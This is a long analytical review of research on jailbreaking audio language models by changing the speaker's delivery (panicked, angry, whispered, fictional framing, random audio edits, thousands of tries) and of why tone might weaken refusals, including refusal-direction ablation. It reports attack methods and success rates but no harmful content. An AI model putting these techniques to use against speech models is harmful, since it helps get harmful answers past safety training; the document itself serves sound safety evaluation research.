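The best-known number from this study is a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the abstract, Yu and colleagues attribute it to the narrative format delivered through synthetic speech and say it far exceeds text-only baselines. But the results section reports that rate for a different experiment, and the fictional requests succeeded at most 92% of the time on Gemini in any style and on any set.

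The 98.26% success rate comes from combining delivery styles with a second existing attack, which refines the wording of each request over 30 rounds before speaking it. With an ordinary synthetic voice, this attack already succeeded on 89.61% of AdvBench requests, so the delivery styles added 8.65 points. Failures fell from about 54 of the 520 requests to about 9.

That is still a substantial reduction in failures. On the two commercial models, adding styles raised the success rate on all three sets, by between 4 and 9 points. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it raised the rate by 14 and 18 points on two sets and lowered it by 7 on the third. But the styled version kept whichever style scored highest in each round, so some of the gain may come from having more options.

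### Two readings of the same control

If delivery can defeat safety training by itself, it should also work on requests with no story around them. Yu and colleagues tested this with two controls. In the first, they gave the commercial models plain JailbreakBench requests in a neutral and an urgent voice, and found the small increases described earlier (0.6 points on GPT-4o Realtime and 1.3 on Gemini 2.0 Flash). In the second, the success rate on GPT-4o was 5% for text, 6% for plain speech and 6% for the authoritative style. They report that the rate stayed below 10% for every model they tried.

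They interpret these controls in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that the urgent tone raised success by up to 30%, and take this as evidence that "delivery style alone can function as an adversarial mechanism". The 30% is a relative increase, equivalent to Gemini's rise of 1.3 points. In the appendix, they conclude that changes in tone alone are "insufficient to overcome the strong alignment filters" of these models and do not meaningfully change the outcome.

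The appendix is closer to what the data show. If the first control used all 300 requests, the urgent voice succeeded on about two more requests than the neutral voice on GPT-4o Realtime and about four more on Gemini. Even if every request that worked in the neutral voice also worked in the urgent one, neither increase would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.5 and p = 0.13).

Both readings could be partly right. Delivery might make a harmful answer somewhat more likely whatever the wording, but matter much more for a request that the model is already close to answering. Comparing the odds of success (successes divided by failures) is a natural way to check this. On GPT-4o Realtime, the urgent voice multiplied the odds by about 1.7 for plain JailbreakBench requests, and the five styles multiplied them by 1.4 to 2.2 for the fictional versions. These proportional effects are similar,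 but the first adds less than one percentage point to a starting success rate of 1%, while the second adds 9 to 19 points to a starting rate of 47%.

This is only suggestive, because the figure for plain requests depends on about two extra successes and Gemini does not follow the pattern. On the fictional version of the same set, the styles slightly lowered the attack success rate against Gemini. If the idea is right, though, an evaluation that uses only plain requests will underestimate how much delivery matters on a well-trained model.

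In the same figures, the wording raised the success rate far more than the delivery did on both models. In a neutral voice, adding the story raised the success rate on JailbreakBench from 1.0% to 47.3% on GPT-4o Realtime, and from 4.3% to 88.0% on Gemini. The average delivery style then added 13 percentage points on GPT-4o Realtime and subtracted 2 on Gemini.

### Human readers and a second synthesiser

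Yu and colleagues repeated the fictional test with human speakers, who read 20 of the AdvBench requests. Unlike Qian and Li's human-speaker check, this one included plain readings for comparison. On GPT-4o, 10 requests worked as text, 9 in a plain human voice and 11 in an authoritative one. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the numbers were 12, 12 and 14.

The researchers conclude that the vulnerability is not an artefact of synthetic speech. The results are compatible with that conclusion but can't establish it. The authoritative readings got only two more requests past each model, which is within the variation expected from asking a model the same question again.

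They also replaced OpenAI's synthesiser with one from Google and tested 50 requests. On GPT-4o, the authoritative style worked on 27 requests and plain speech on 22. On Gemini, the counts were 39 and 38. As in the human test, the authoritative style did better, but the difference is hard to distinguish from chance. Both tests fit the main results, in which the authoritative style added 5.6 points on GPT-4o Realtime and 3.7 on Gemini for requests from the same source.

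### Emotional wording and emotional voices together

In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the wording differently, by having GPT-4 rewrite harmful requests to sound sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, happy, surprised or neutral without changing their meaning. They then synthesised the requests in voices that varied in emotion, age (five groups) and gender (male or female), giving 70 combinations.

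The study tested four open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and MERaLiON, which was developed in Singapore. Its main measure was a success rate, for which an automatic classifier checked whether the model directly answered the harmful request.

Li and colleagues tested emotional voices and emotional wording separately on 200 AdvBench requests before combining them. An emotional voice with the original wording raised the success rate by 9.1 points on average. Emotional wording drew about 3.9 times as many answers without a stock refusal phrase as emotional voices did. Ultravox was the exception, with a success rate 21.6 points higher for emotional voices than for emotional wording. This is surprising because Ultravox behaved almost exactly like a cascaded system when sorting news stories.

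These tests isolate prosody less well than Qian and Li's same-voice comparison. The synthesiser imitated recordings of different people for different styles, so changing the emotion could also change the speaker.

### Separating the words from the voice

Li and colleagues then added the changes one at a time, testing each version on the four models with three tries per request. They began with the original wording in an ordinary synthetic voice, then added emotional rewording, and then used voices chosen at random from the 70 combinations. Finally, they trained a small network to choose the combination that seemed most likely to work for each request. The table shows the success rate at each stage.

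| Model | Original wording, plain voice (%) | Emotional wording, plain voice (%) | Emotional wording, random voice (%) | Style chosen for each request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 22.2 |
| MERaLiON | 4.0 | 20.5 | 35.1 | 37.8 |
| Ultravox | 4.0 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |

On Qwen2-Audio, the whole method added 20.5 points. Emotional wording accounted for 5.3 of them, varying the voice for 1.9, and choosing the style for each request for 13.3. That last step changed the wording as well as the voice, because each emotion came with its own rewritten request. If the network chose "surprised", for example, the model received surprised words in a surprised voice. The voice could therefore account for anywhere from about 2 points, if none of the 13.3 came from it, to about 15, if all of them did. The design can't narrow this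 range because it has no version that chooses only the voice.

The voice made far more difference on MERaLiON. Emotional wording added 16.5 points, random voices added another 14.6, and choosing the style added only 2.7. On Ultravox, random voices added 9.4 points, more than emotional wording and style choice combined. For both models, an attacker would gain little by matching the voice to the request instead of picking one at random.

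The smaller differences here could easily change with a different set of requests. Li and colleagues evaluated the method on 50 requests that they had not used to train the network, so the 1.9 points that random voices added on Qwen2-Audio equal about one request. They repeated each test five times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but not the chance that the 50 requests were unusual.

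The voice's share also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Besides the success rate, they report a toxicity score, the share of answers that a language model rated above 4 on a scale from 0 to 9 for how harmful and complete they were. On Qwen2-Audio, this score was 24.0% for the original requests, 25.2% with emotional wording, 44.7% with random voices and 47.0% with a chosen style. Random voices therefore added 19.5 points, while emotional wording and the chosen style together added 3.5. On Ultravox, by contrast, random voices added 9.4 points to the success rate but only 2.1 to the toxicity score.

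A third measure, the share of answers that broke a set of safety policies, agrees more closely with the success rate on Qwen2-Audio. That share rose by 1.7 points with emotional wording, 1.9 with random voices and 6.6 with a chosen style. MERaLiON is the only model where random voices made a large difference to both the success rate and the toxicity score, so its results are the study's strongest evidence that voice adds to the effect of rewording.

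Expressive speech added less when the wording had already been heavily optimised. Li and colleagues applied their full method to requests that an existing automated attack had rewritten. On MERaLiON, that attack succeeded 52.8% of the time on its own and 47.9% when combined with their method. This resembles the Gemini result in Yu and colleagues' study, where the story already worked on most requests and the voice added almost nothing. The resemblance is imperfect because the combination raised the success rate on the other three models, where the rewritten requests alone had worked at most 11.8% of the time.

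Qian and Li found roughly the same success rate when they re-ran the full method on Qwen2-Audio. With six tries per request, it worked on 27 of 95 requests (28.4%), fewer than the 44 that worked with their own six deliveries and no rewording.

### Older voices and male voices

Li and colleagues also varied the speaker's apparent age and gender while keeping the original wording. Averaged over the four models, the success rate was 13.3 points higher with elderly voices than with children's voices, and 8.3 points higher with male voices than with female ones. The pattern held for every model. After training, the network that chose styles also picked male voices more often than female ones and rarely picked a child's.

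They suggest that the models are more vulnerable to low-pitched voices. That fits both comparisons, but children, adults and elderly people differ in much more than pitch, including speaking rate and voice quality. Testing the explanation would require changing only the pitch of one speaker's recordings. The gender gap is nearly as large as the average effect of an emotional voice in the same study.

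Later evidence is less consistent. *Safety for Whom?* played 290 identical items to Qwen2.5-Omni in different voices and found no difference by age or sex distinguishable from zero. Its items were questions about first-person videos, so it measured everyday safety behaviour rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Both results may be right, but then the preference for older or male speakers would appear only under attack, which is a narrower finding than Li and colleagues suggest. In the false-refusal test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni was more likely to refuse harmless requests in a man's voice, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to comply with men.

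The network's choice of emotions is also hard to explain by tone alone. On all four models, it selected surprised and happy styles more often than angry and disgusted ones. Yet anger was one of the most effective deliveries in Qian and Li's matched-text test on Qwen2-Audio. Wording may account for the difference, since each emotion also changed what the speaker said. On MERaLiON, surprised wording alone had a success rate 8.6 points higher than the next best emotion.

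### Transfer to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Li and colleagues tested whether the attack would carry over to commercial models by applying the style choices their network had learned on Qwen2-Audio, unchanged, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They combined these styles with four ways of presenting the request: the original wording, two kinds of automated rewriting, and a version that spelled out a harmful word letter by letter.

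The success rate rose in all four cases on both GPT-4o and Gemini. On GPT-4o, the more robust of the two, it rose by 2.1 to 9.5 points. The toxicity score rose by an average of 4.7 points on GPT-4o and 9.7 on Gemini. So some of what worked on a small open model also worked on these larger closed ones.

These gains come from the full method. Li and colleagues added the changes one at a time on the open models but not on the commercial ones, so emotional wording could account for most of the increase on GPT-4o or very little of it. The same limitation applies to a check with a second synthesiser on the four open models, where the full method raised the success rate by 10 to 21 points. The commercial models were preview versions from October 2024 and April 2025.

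## Why do the studies disagree about the size of the effect?

The studies disagree partly because they count successful attacks differently. Allowing more tries per request, or counting vaguer answers as harmful, produces a higher success rate. But these differences don't explain the sharpest conflict, which is over Qwen2-Audio. Feng and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers to between 1% and 3% of requests in every emotion they tried. Qian and Li found rates of 29% to 40% in every delivery except the neutral one.

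### Two experiments on Qwen2-Audio

Anger is the only emotion that both teams tested under the same name.

| | Feng and colleagues | Qian and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 95 from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public set |
| Voice generator | CosyVoice 2, imitating clips of actors | Microsoft's Azure service |
| Input to the model | Speech, plus a written prompt to respond to it | Speech |
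| Judge | GPT-4o | Majority of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama Guard 3 and a keyword classifier |
| Length rule | None stated | More than 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of substantive content |
| Harmful answers, neutral voice | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Harmful answers, angry voice | 1.2% | 36.8% |

Feng and colleagues averaged their results over mild, moderate and strong anger, but averaging can't have hidden an effect as large as Qian and Li's. Even if all 18 harmful answers to angry speech had come from the strongest anger, the rate of harmful answers at that intensity would have been only 3.5%.

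Easier requests or a more lenient judge would normally raise the rate for neutral speech too. The neutral rates are close (8 harmful answers out of 520 and 4 out of 95), and the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.1). So whatever differs between the two experiments seems to affect mainly the results for expressive speech.

Feng and colleagues also checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and found one in 97% of the answers to angry requests, which is another reason the judge is an unlikely explanation. A different judge would reach Qian and Li's rate on the same answers only if it found harmful content in about a third of those refusals, and GPT-4o found almost none. Qian and Li's length rule also makes their test stricter, which should lower their rate.

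The choice of requests could still matter. If Qian and Li's set contains many requests that Qwen2-Audio only narrowly refuses in a neutral voice, a small change in delivery would be enough to make the model comply. Qian and Li do not say how many of their requests came from each source, and they have not released the recordings, so other researchers can't check whether it does.

The studies may also disagree because their recordings differed, even for the same emotion. Feng and colleagues' angry recordings lasted 7.41 seconds on average, exactly as long as their neutral ones, whereas Qian and Li's angry speech was 17% faster than their neutral speech. Feng and colleagues' requests averaged 12.1 words, so their recordings ran at about 87 to 104 words per minute across all emotions, counting any silence at the ends. Even Qian and Li's whispered speech was faster, at 120 words per minute. Speed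 alone can't explain the results, though, since whispering worked much better than neutral speech, which was faster.

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an ordinary choice of voice can matter. It tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the requests (about 18) in Google's default synthetic voice, 6.9% to 7.7% with three other voice generators, and 7.2% with human speakers. With two American voices from Google, one male and one female, the rate was 15.4% for each (about 38 requests).

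Peng and colleagues conclude that the voice generally matters little, which is true of their average across models. But for Qwen2-Audio, changing the voice mattered more than any emotion did in Feng and colleagues' test. Gender is unlikely to be the reason, because the male and female voices had the same rate. They may have shared some other property that the default voice lacked. Even so, changing the voice only doubled the rate, while anger raised Qian and Li's rate almost ninefold.

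Finally, the written prompt may have made Qwen2-Audio less sensitive to tone by giving it an instruction that did not depend on the voice. Neither team reports testing with and without such a prompt. Other researchers could already run that test on Feng and colleagues' recordings, which are public.

### Six deliveries, mostly the same successes

How much extra tries inflate a success rate depends on whether they work on the same requests. If a request's chances of success in six deliveries are p₁ to p₆, and the outcomes are independent, then:

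chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)(1 − p₆)

Qian and Li's failure rates on Qwen2-Audio, in the order neutral, panicked, angry, fast, commanding and whispered, give:

1 − (0.958 × 0.600 × 0.632 × 0.663 × 0.695 × 0.705) ≈ 0.88

At least one delivery succeeded on 46% of the requests. A panicked delivery worked on 38 requests, and the other five deliveries added only six more. If the deliveries had failed independently, about 88% of the requests would have succeeded at least once.

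The total is close to 38, the lowest value possible, which it would reach if the other five deliveries worked only on requests that also worked with panic. The remaining 51 requests failed in all six deliveries. Success therefore depended heavily on the request, and the expressive styles were largely interchangeable.

The overlap also makes it less likely that the studies disagree because Feng and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token. If panic gave every request a 40% chance of a harmful answer, greedy decoding could hide most of the effect by always producing the more likely refusal. But the harmful answers would then be scattered across many requests. Instead, the same speaker's other deliveries added only two requests to those that had received harmful answers with panic. A harmful answer was probably the most likely one for these requests,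 so greedy decoding should have shown the effect.

### Thousands of tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) allowed many more tries, up to 7,200 for each audio request. The researchers started with human recordings of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Software randomly changed the speed, pitch and volume and added background speech, noise and music. The researchers kept trying new versions of a request until one got a harmful answer or they reached the limit.

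At that limit, the attack success rate was 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% on GPT-4o Realtime and 87% on DiVA, an open model. The rate rose with the number of tries N roughly according to a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b were 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries would halve the left-hand side, so the success rate would rise to its square root. A rate of 25% would become 50%, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 71%. The curve was regular enough that Hughes and colleagues could predict the audio results at 7,200 tries from the first 1,000 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

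Repetition accounts for some of this, because a model that samples its words at random may eventually give a harmful answer to an unchanged recording. Hughes and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by playing the unedited audio 500 times. Edited versions succeeded on three times as many requests as the repeated audio on GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither Qian and Li nor Cheng and colleagues report this kind of control for their multiple-try results.

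However, no particular edit was reliable. None of 480 random combinations of edits worked on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model. Recordings that had already worked got another harmful answer only 15% of the time on average when replayed. Speeding up a recording by 10% before applying the same edits cut its reliability by a factor of ten.

Hughes and colleagues also tested changes one at a time, including synthetic voices with different emotions, and found that these raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points. The emotional voices belonged to different synthetic speakers, so this was not a clean comparison of the same text spoken with different emotions. Still, the result is closer to Feng and colleagues' small effects than to Qian and Li's large ones, though the models were different.

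One result from Hughes and colleagues does agree with Qian and Li's. They gave each request a difficulty score, based on how many of the 480 combinations failed, and compared the scores across several voices, including laughing and nervous ones. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores for every pair of voices had a correlation above 0.5, so requests that were hard to get through in one voice tended to be hard in the others.

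### Refusal phrases, harmful answers and judging errors

Qian and Li's version of this attack, with about 7,000 tries, succeeded on only 13.2% of requests to GPT-4o. They attribute the difference from the original study to their stricter judging. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even an incomplete answer that might fail Qian and Li's majority vote or length rule. The requests, recordings and version of GPT-4o also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judging.

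Extra tries also give an automated judge more chances to make a mistake. In a check of 180 answers, Peng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 1.7% for their judge. If errors at that rate were independent, a request that produced no harmful answers would have about a 10% chance of being counted as a success after six tries, and would almost certainly be counted as one after 600. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge may repeatedly misread similar answers. Hughes and colleagues dealt with false positives by reviewing every apparent success by hand.

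The measured effect can depend heavily on how success is defined, even when the answers are the same. In Feng and colleagues' tests, moving from written to spoken requests raised SALMONN 7B's non-refusal rate by 67 percentage points but its unsafe rate by only 4.5. Someone who only searched for refusal phrases would conclude that speech had almost destroyed the model's safety training, even though most of the new non-refusals were not harmful answers.

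Counting answers without stock refusal phrases can also underestimate how many are unsafe. Only 8.9% of SpeechGPT's answers to written requests lacked such a phrase, but GPT-4o judged 19.0% of all the answers unsafe. Many of the unsafe answers must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

Judging the content avoids these problems, but the measured success rate still depends on the threshold. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 4 or 5 as successful attacks. A score of 4 requires clearly prohibited content but not complete compliance. Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled the answer harmful and the answer exceeded 50 words. The length rule excludes short replies such as "Sure" with no useful answer after it, which Peng and colleagues often saw from Gemini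 2.0 Flash and SALMONN.

Strictness doesn't explain all the differences between these two studies. Unedited speech succeeded against Qwen2-Audio 16.8% of the time with Cheng and colleagues' openly harmful questions and 7.3% of the time with Peng and colleagues' requests. Against GPT-4o's audio version, the rates were 0.7% and 3.3%. If one test were simply stricter, both models should have had lower rates on it. The mix of requests probably matters too, because models differ in which topics they refuse.

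### Delivery or signal processing?

Cheng and colleagues' Jailbreak-AudioBench measures how 20 audio edits change the success of harmful questions. It has 4,700 questions, of which 2,497 are openly harmful and 2,203 are less direct. Several edits have names that suggest a way of speaking, but only some of them resemble what a speaker would do.

| Edit | What the software does | Is it a change of delivery? |
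|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Generates speech with laughing or screaming | Yes |
| Speed | Plays the speech at 0.5 or 1.5 times the normal rate | Yes, but pauses and emphasis do not adapt |
| Emphasis | Makes part of the recording 2, 5 or 10 times louder | Only roughly |
| Intonation | Raises the pitch in steps during the recording | Only roughly |
| Tone | Shifts the pitch of the whole recording by 4 or 8 semitones | Partly, but it also changes the apparent speaker |
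| Accent | Imitates one of three celebrities | Mainly a change of speaker |
| Background noise | Adds a crowd, a machine or white noise | No |

The "tone" edit multiplies every frequency by 2^(s/12), where s is the number of semitones, so a shift of eight semitones raises a 200-hertz voice to about 317 hertz. The most extreme "intonation" edit raises the pitch by 12 semitones, a full octave, in equal steps. These edits test whether a model is robust to altered audio, so a null result is weak evidence about how it would respond to a convincingly angry speaker.

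On Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits lowered the success rate for openly harmful questions. The laughing edit lowered it by 4.4 percentage points, slightly more than the scream edit. This is a third result for the same model, and even the edits most like emotional delivery had the opposite effect to the one Qian and Li found.

Combining edits and allowing many tries produced much higher success rates. Cheng and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 262 openly harmful questions by combining accents or emotions with changes in volume, speed and background noise. At least one version worked on 48.8% of the questions on Qwen2-Audio, compared with 13.3% for the unedited recordings. On GPT-4o's audio version, the rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4%. Yet if each of the 32 tries had an independent 13.3% chance of success, at least one would have worked on 99% of the questions, so here too the successes were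 probably concentrated on the same few requests. Because each version changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from emotion.

JALMBench covers more kinds of attack but has even less evidence about delivery. It compares text and speech, and tests four jailbreaks that change the wording and four designed for audio. On average, models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of plain written requests and 21.5% of plain spoken ones. The rate rose to 45.4% with 18 edited versions per request, based on Cheng and colleagues' edits, and to 54.2% with 600 versions, based on Hughes and colleagues' method. Peng and colleagues left out the laughing and screaming edits and acknowledge that they did not cover emotional prosody exhaustively.

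A 2026 comparison by Feng and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its "acoustic" attack allows 20 tries and often translates the request, so only 283 of its 2,000 recordings are in English.

### Old models, new papers

Even the recent papers mostly tested models from 2023 to 2025. The table covers the studies that varied how a harmful request sounds, including those on reworded requests. It omits the 2026 comparison.

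| First released | Models tested |
|---|---|
| 2023 | SpeechGPT, SALMONN, BLSP |
| 2024 | Qwen2-Audio, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o's audio versions, Ultravox, MERaLiON, Typhoon-audio, DiVA, LLaMA-Omni, GLM-4-Voice, Freeze-Omni, Spirit LM, VITA-1.0 |
| 2025 | VITA-1.5, MiniCPM-o-2.6, R1-AQA, Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Qian and Li published their results in July 2026, when Qwen2-Audio was two years old. The newest model in their study, Gemini 2.0 Flash, dates from December 2024. The 2026 comparison includes newer open models, such as Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, but no commercial ones. None of these studies tested GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

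Newer models may have better safety training, but they may also be more sensitive to the speaker's tone. We can't tell from the published results which matters more. Qwen2.5-Omni gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen2-Audio in Feng and colleagues' emotion test, but both models' rates were so low that the comparison is little help in predicting how a newer model would respond to Qian and Li's recordings.

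## Why would a tone of voice weaken a refusal?

Researchers do not know yet. They have proposed four main explanations, but no experiment has compared all four. The evidence so far fits gaps in safety training and general disturbance of the model better than the idea that models have learned to help people who sound distressed.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | The model learned to refuse from text and calm speech | Any unfamiliar delivery can weaken refusals, whatever it expresses |
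| Social response | The model learned to help people in distress and obey people who sound in charge | Panicked and commanding voices work best, and only on models that pick up the tone |
| Mishearing | Expressive speech makes the model miss or mistake an alarming word | Delivery has no effect when the model gets the words right |
| General disturbance | Unusual sound disrupts the model's processing | Effects go in both directions, and even irrelevant audio can change an answer |

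These explanations can overlap. Whispering, for instance, may be both rare in safety training and hard to transcribe.

### Refusals learned from text

Developers usually build an audio-native model by attaching an audio encoder to a text model that has already had safety training. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested whether such models still depend on that training when they refuse a spoken request.

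They looked for a refusal direction, using a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues published for text models in 2024. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations for requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests it answers, and subtract:

refusal direction = average activations (refused requests) − average activations (answered requests)

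Projecting a new input's activations onto this direction gives a number that is higher the more the input resembles the refused requests. Researchers can also remove the direction from the activations and see whether the model still refuses.

Foo and Lee used 588 harmful spoken requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject, and took the difference between the two groups as their direction. To measure how strongly a model leaned towards refusing, they compared the probabilities of different first words:

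refusal margin = log(probability of a refusing opener, such as "I'm" ÷ probability of a compliant opener, such as "Sure")

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin for harmful requests was 6.85, which makes a refusing opener about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Deleting the direction at layer 16 of 28 in the language model lowered the margin to −0.25, making a compliant opener slightly more likely. Deleting the equivalent direction at the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model, lowered the margin by only about 0.01. The other four models showed the same contrast between the language model and the parts that feed it. A direction calculated from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one calculated from speech.

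So these models depend heavily on what the language model learned from text when they refuse a spoken request, as the training-gap explanation assumes. The size of the effect is less certain. Foo and Lee wrote their harmless requests from templates, and when they substituted naturally worded ones, deleting the direction lowered the margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10. They also used only ordinary synthetic voices, so they did not test whether expressive speech weakens the inherited refusals.

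Li and colleagues found some evidence that speech in general might weaken a refusal. They plotted the final-layer activations of Qwen2-Audio, MERaLiON and Ultravox in two dimensions. Typed harmful and harmless requests were partly separate, but spoken ones often overlapped. Adding emotional wording and delivery moved the harmful requests away from the plain spoken requests, both harmful and harmless.

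The overlap could mean that these models are worse at recognising harm in speech, or it could come from the plotting method, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make separate groups appear to overlap. Foo and Lee could tell harmful spoken requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-Omni, which Li and colleagues did not plot, although the templates probably made this easier. They could do so even at layer 8, where deleting the direction barely affected the margin. A layer can therefore contain information about harm that has little influence on refusals.

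### Tone and the refusal direction

Qian and Li looked for a refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio and measured how delivery moved the activations along it. The projection was +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. Emotional delivery also lowered similarity to the average refusal at layer 14 from 0.92 to 0.65.

Fast speech moved the projection by 0.60, about four fifths as far as panic did. Fast speech doesn't have to convey distress, so most of the shift may have little to do with emotion. The projections also don't match the attack success rates exactly, since commanding speech moved further from refusal than fast speech but worked on slightly fewer requests.

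Qian and Li used activation patching to find out whether a particular part of the model was responsible. This method replaces some of a model's activations during a run and checks whether the answer changes. They first scored 784 attention heads, which pass information between parts of the input. Each head's score was the product of how well its activations distinguished harmful from refusal-related cases and how far panic shifted it relative to neutral speech. The highest-scoring head was in layer 14.

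Qian and Li then patched that head on examples they had not used to select it. Restoring benign activations made harmful answers less frequent, random activations changed little, and a half-and-half mixture had an intermediate effect. They report the direction of these changes but not their size.

They call the whole analysis exploratory. It covers one open model and uses 200 examples separate from the main experiment. The patching suggests where to look but does not establish a unique or general mechanism. They also say they cannot rule out unfamiliar input, changes in the model's attention, or something like empathy as explanations.

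Even with more data, the projections could not distinguish between the four explanations, because all four predict a shift away from refusal. For example, if Qwen2-Audio misheard a dangerous request as a harmless one, its activations would probably also shift away from refusal.

A shift away from refusal does not always produce a harmful answer. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal margin by roughly similar amounts in four models. This turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with higher margins, so they may still have leaned towards refusal after the drop.

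### Do models pick up distress?

The social explanation requires a model to connect how a voice sounds with the speaker's situation. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, an August 2026 audit of 11 models, suggests that many do this poorly. Each model received a sentence spoken with one of two emotions and chose the more suitable of two replies, so random guessing would score 50%. Without a hint about tone, no model scored above 55.2%. When the prompt told them to focus on emotion and prosody, Gemini 3 Pro reached 65.3%, but GPT-4o scored 53.8%, DeSTA2.5-Audio 47.9% and Qwen2.5-Omni 47.1%.

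Seven students also found this task hard, scoring between 54% and 72%, so the models' low scores partly reflect subtle emotions or replies that were hard to choose between. The gap between people and models was much clearer in longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated. In those conversations, people scored between 88% and 94%, and no model scored above 54.5%.

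The audit also separated failing to detect a tone from failing to act on it. In one test, the models had to name the emotion. In another, they were told the emotion in writing and had to choose a reply. GPT-4o often failed to identify the emotion. Gemini 3 Pro could tell the tones apart but did not reliably use the difference. On items where it passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had only the audio. Its score rose to 91.0% when it was given both spoken versions of a sentence and matched them to the two replies.

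These results make a social response less likely in GPT-4o and the open models, but they don't rule it out. The models judged replies instead of writing their own, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a tone can affect a model even when the model does not report that tone. Panic may also be easier to detect than the emotions in the audit, which included surprise and sadness. The audit also left out Qwen2-Audio, the model on which Qian and Li found their largest effects.

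The strongest behavioural evidence for a social response is that requests about self-harm succeeded more often than those in any other category in Qian and Li's experiment. They write that this is consistent with the model treating distress as a sign of a crisis. But requests about illegal activities succeeded nearly as often, and it is less obvious why a crisis would make a model help with those.

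Comparing the deliveries also gives little support to the social explanation. Panic worked on only six more requests than fast speech. The commanding voice was about as successful as whispering, though it should have done clearly better if the model had learned to obey authority.

### Could the models have misheard?

Qian and Li dropped any request whose transcript differed from the script by at least 5% of the words, so a single wrong word was enough to exclude a request of up to 20 words. This check shows that the recordings were intelligible, but not that Qwen2-Audio recognized the same words.

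Panicked, fast and whispered speech mostly worked on the same requests, which also counts against the mishearing explanation. These styles distort words in different ways, so if mishearing were the main cause, they should often have worked on different requests. Mishearing could still explain the overlap if refusing each of those requests depended on hearing one alarming word that was easy to miss in any unusual voice.

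Asking Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the recordings would be a useful but imperfect check, because a model can transcribe words correctly when asked and still process them less reliably while answering.

### Harmless recordings and typed requests

In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the model a typed jailbreak attempt along with a recording of someone saying a harmless sentence. Because the harmful request was typed, if the recording changed the answer, it could not have been because the model misheard the request.

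In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 64 typed jailbreak attempts, five times each, and sorted them by how well they worked. The 12 strongest succeeded about 76% of the time and the 33 weakest about 8%. When recordings were added, the weak and middling attempts became more successful and the strong ones less so. The researchers conclude that the audio interferes with the model's processing, because a recording that simply made the model more compliant should have helped every attempt.

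Chance could explain some of this pattern. Each attempt was tried only five times, so luck would have put some in the strong group and others in the weak group. On a second round, the strong group would tend to do worse and the weak group better, even without audio. Wang and colleagues do not report a second text-only round for these groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the recordings caused.

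They then tested ten models, adding recordings only when the typed attempt alone had failed. On one public set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 56.1% to 75.6% on GPT-4o's audio version, from 34.5% to 93.1% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 51.0% to 100% on Qwen2.5-Omni. These gains include the benefit of extra tries.

A comparison with an ordinary synthetic voice suggests that the style of the voice mattered less than these figures imply.

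| Input | GPT-4o audio version (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed attempt only | 56.1 | 51.0 |
| With recordings in an ordinary voice | 71.1 | 85.2 |
| With recordings in the main set of voices | 75.6 | 100.0 |

On both models, the ordinary voice produced at least two thirds of the increase. On GPT-4o, the difference between the last two rows may not be real. The percentages correspond to 32 of 45 requests and 31 of 41. The totals differ because the automated judge sometimes refused to score an answer. The gain from the ordinary voice could come from the extra tries, the presence of any audio, or the spoken words, since some of the harmless sentences encouraged the model to help.

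Wang and colleagues also compared the most and least successful voices. The successful ones tended to be higher-pitched, faster and more energetic, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models prioritize helpfulness when a speaker sounds urgent. The successful voices also tended to sound cheerful, while the unsuccessful ones sounded angry, sad or afraid. The researchers suggest that models may confuse a pleasant voice with a safe request. Both ideas are possible, but the social account becomes hard to disprove if it explains urgent voices one way and cheerful voices another.

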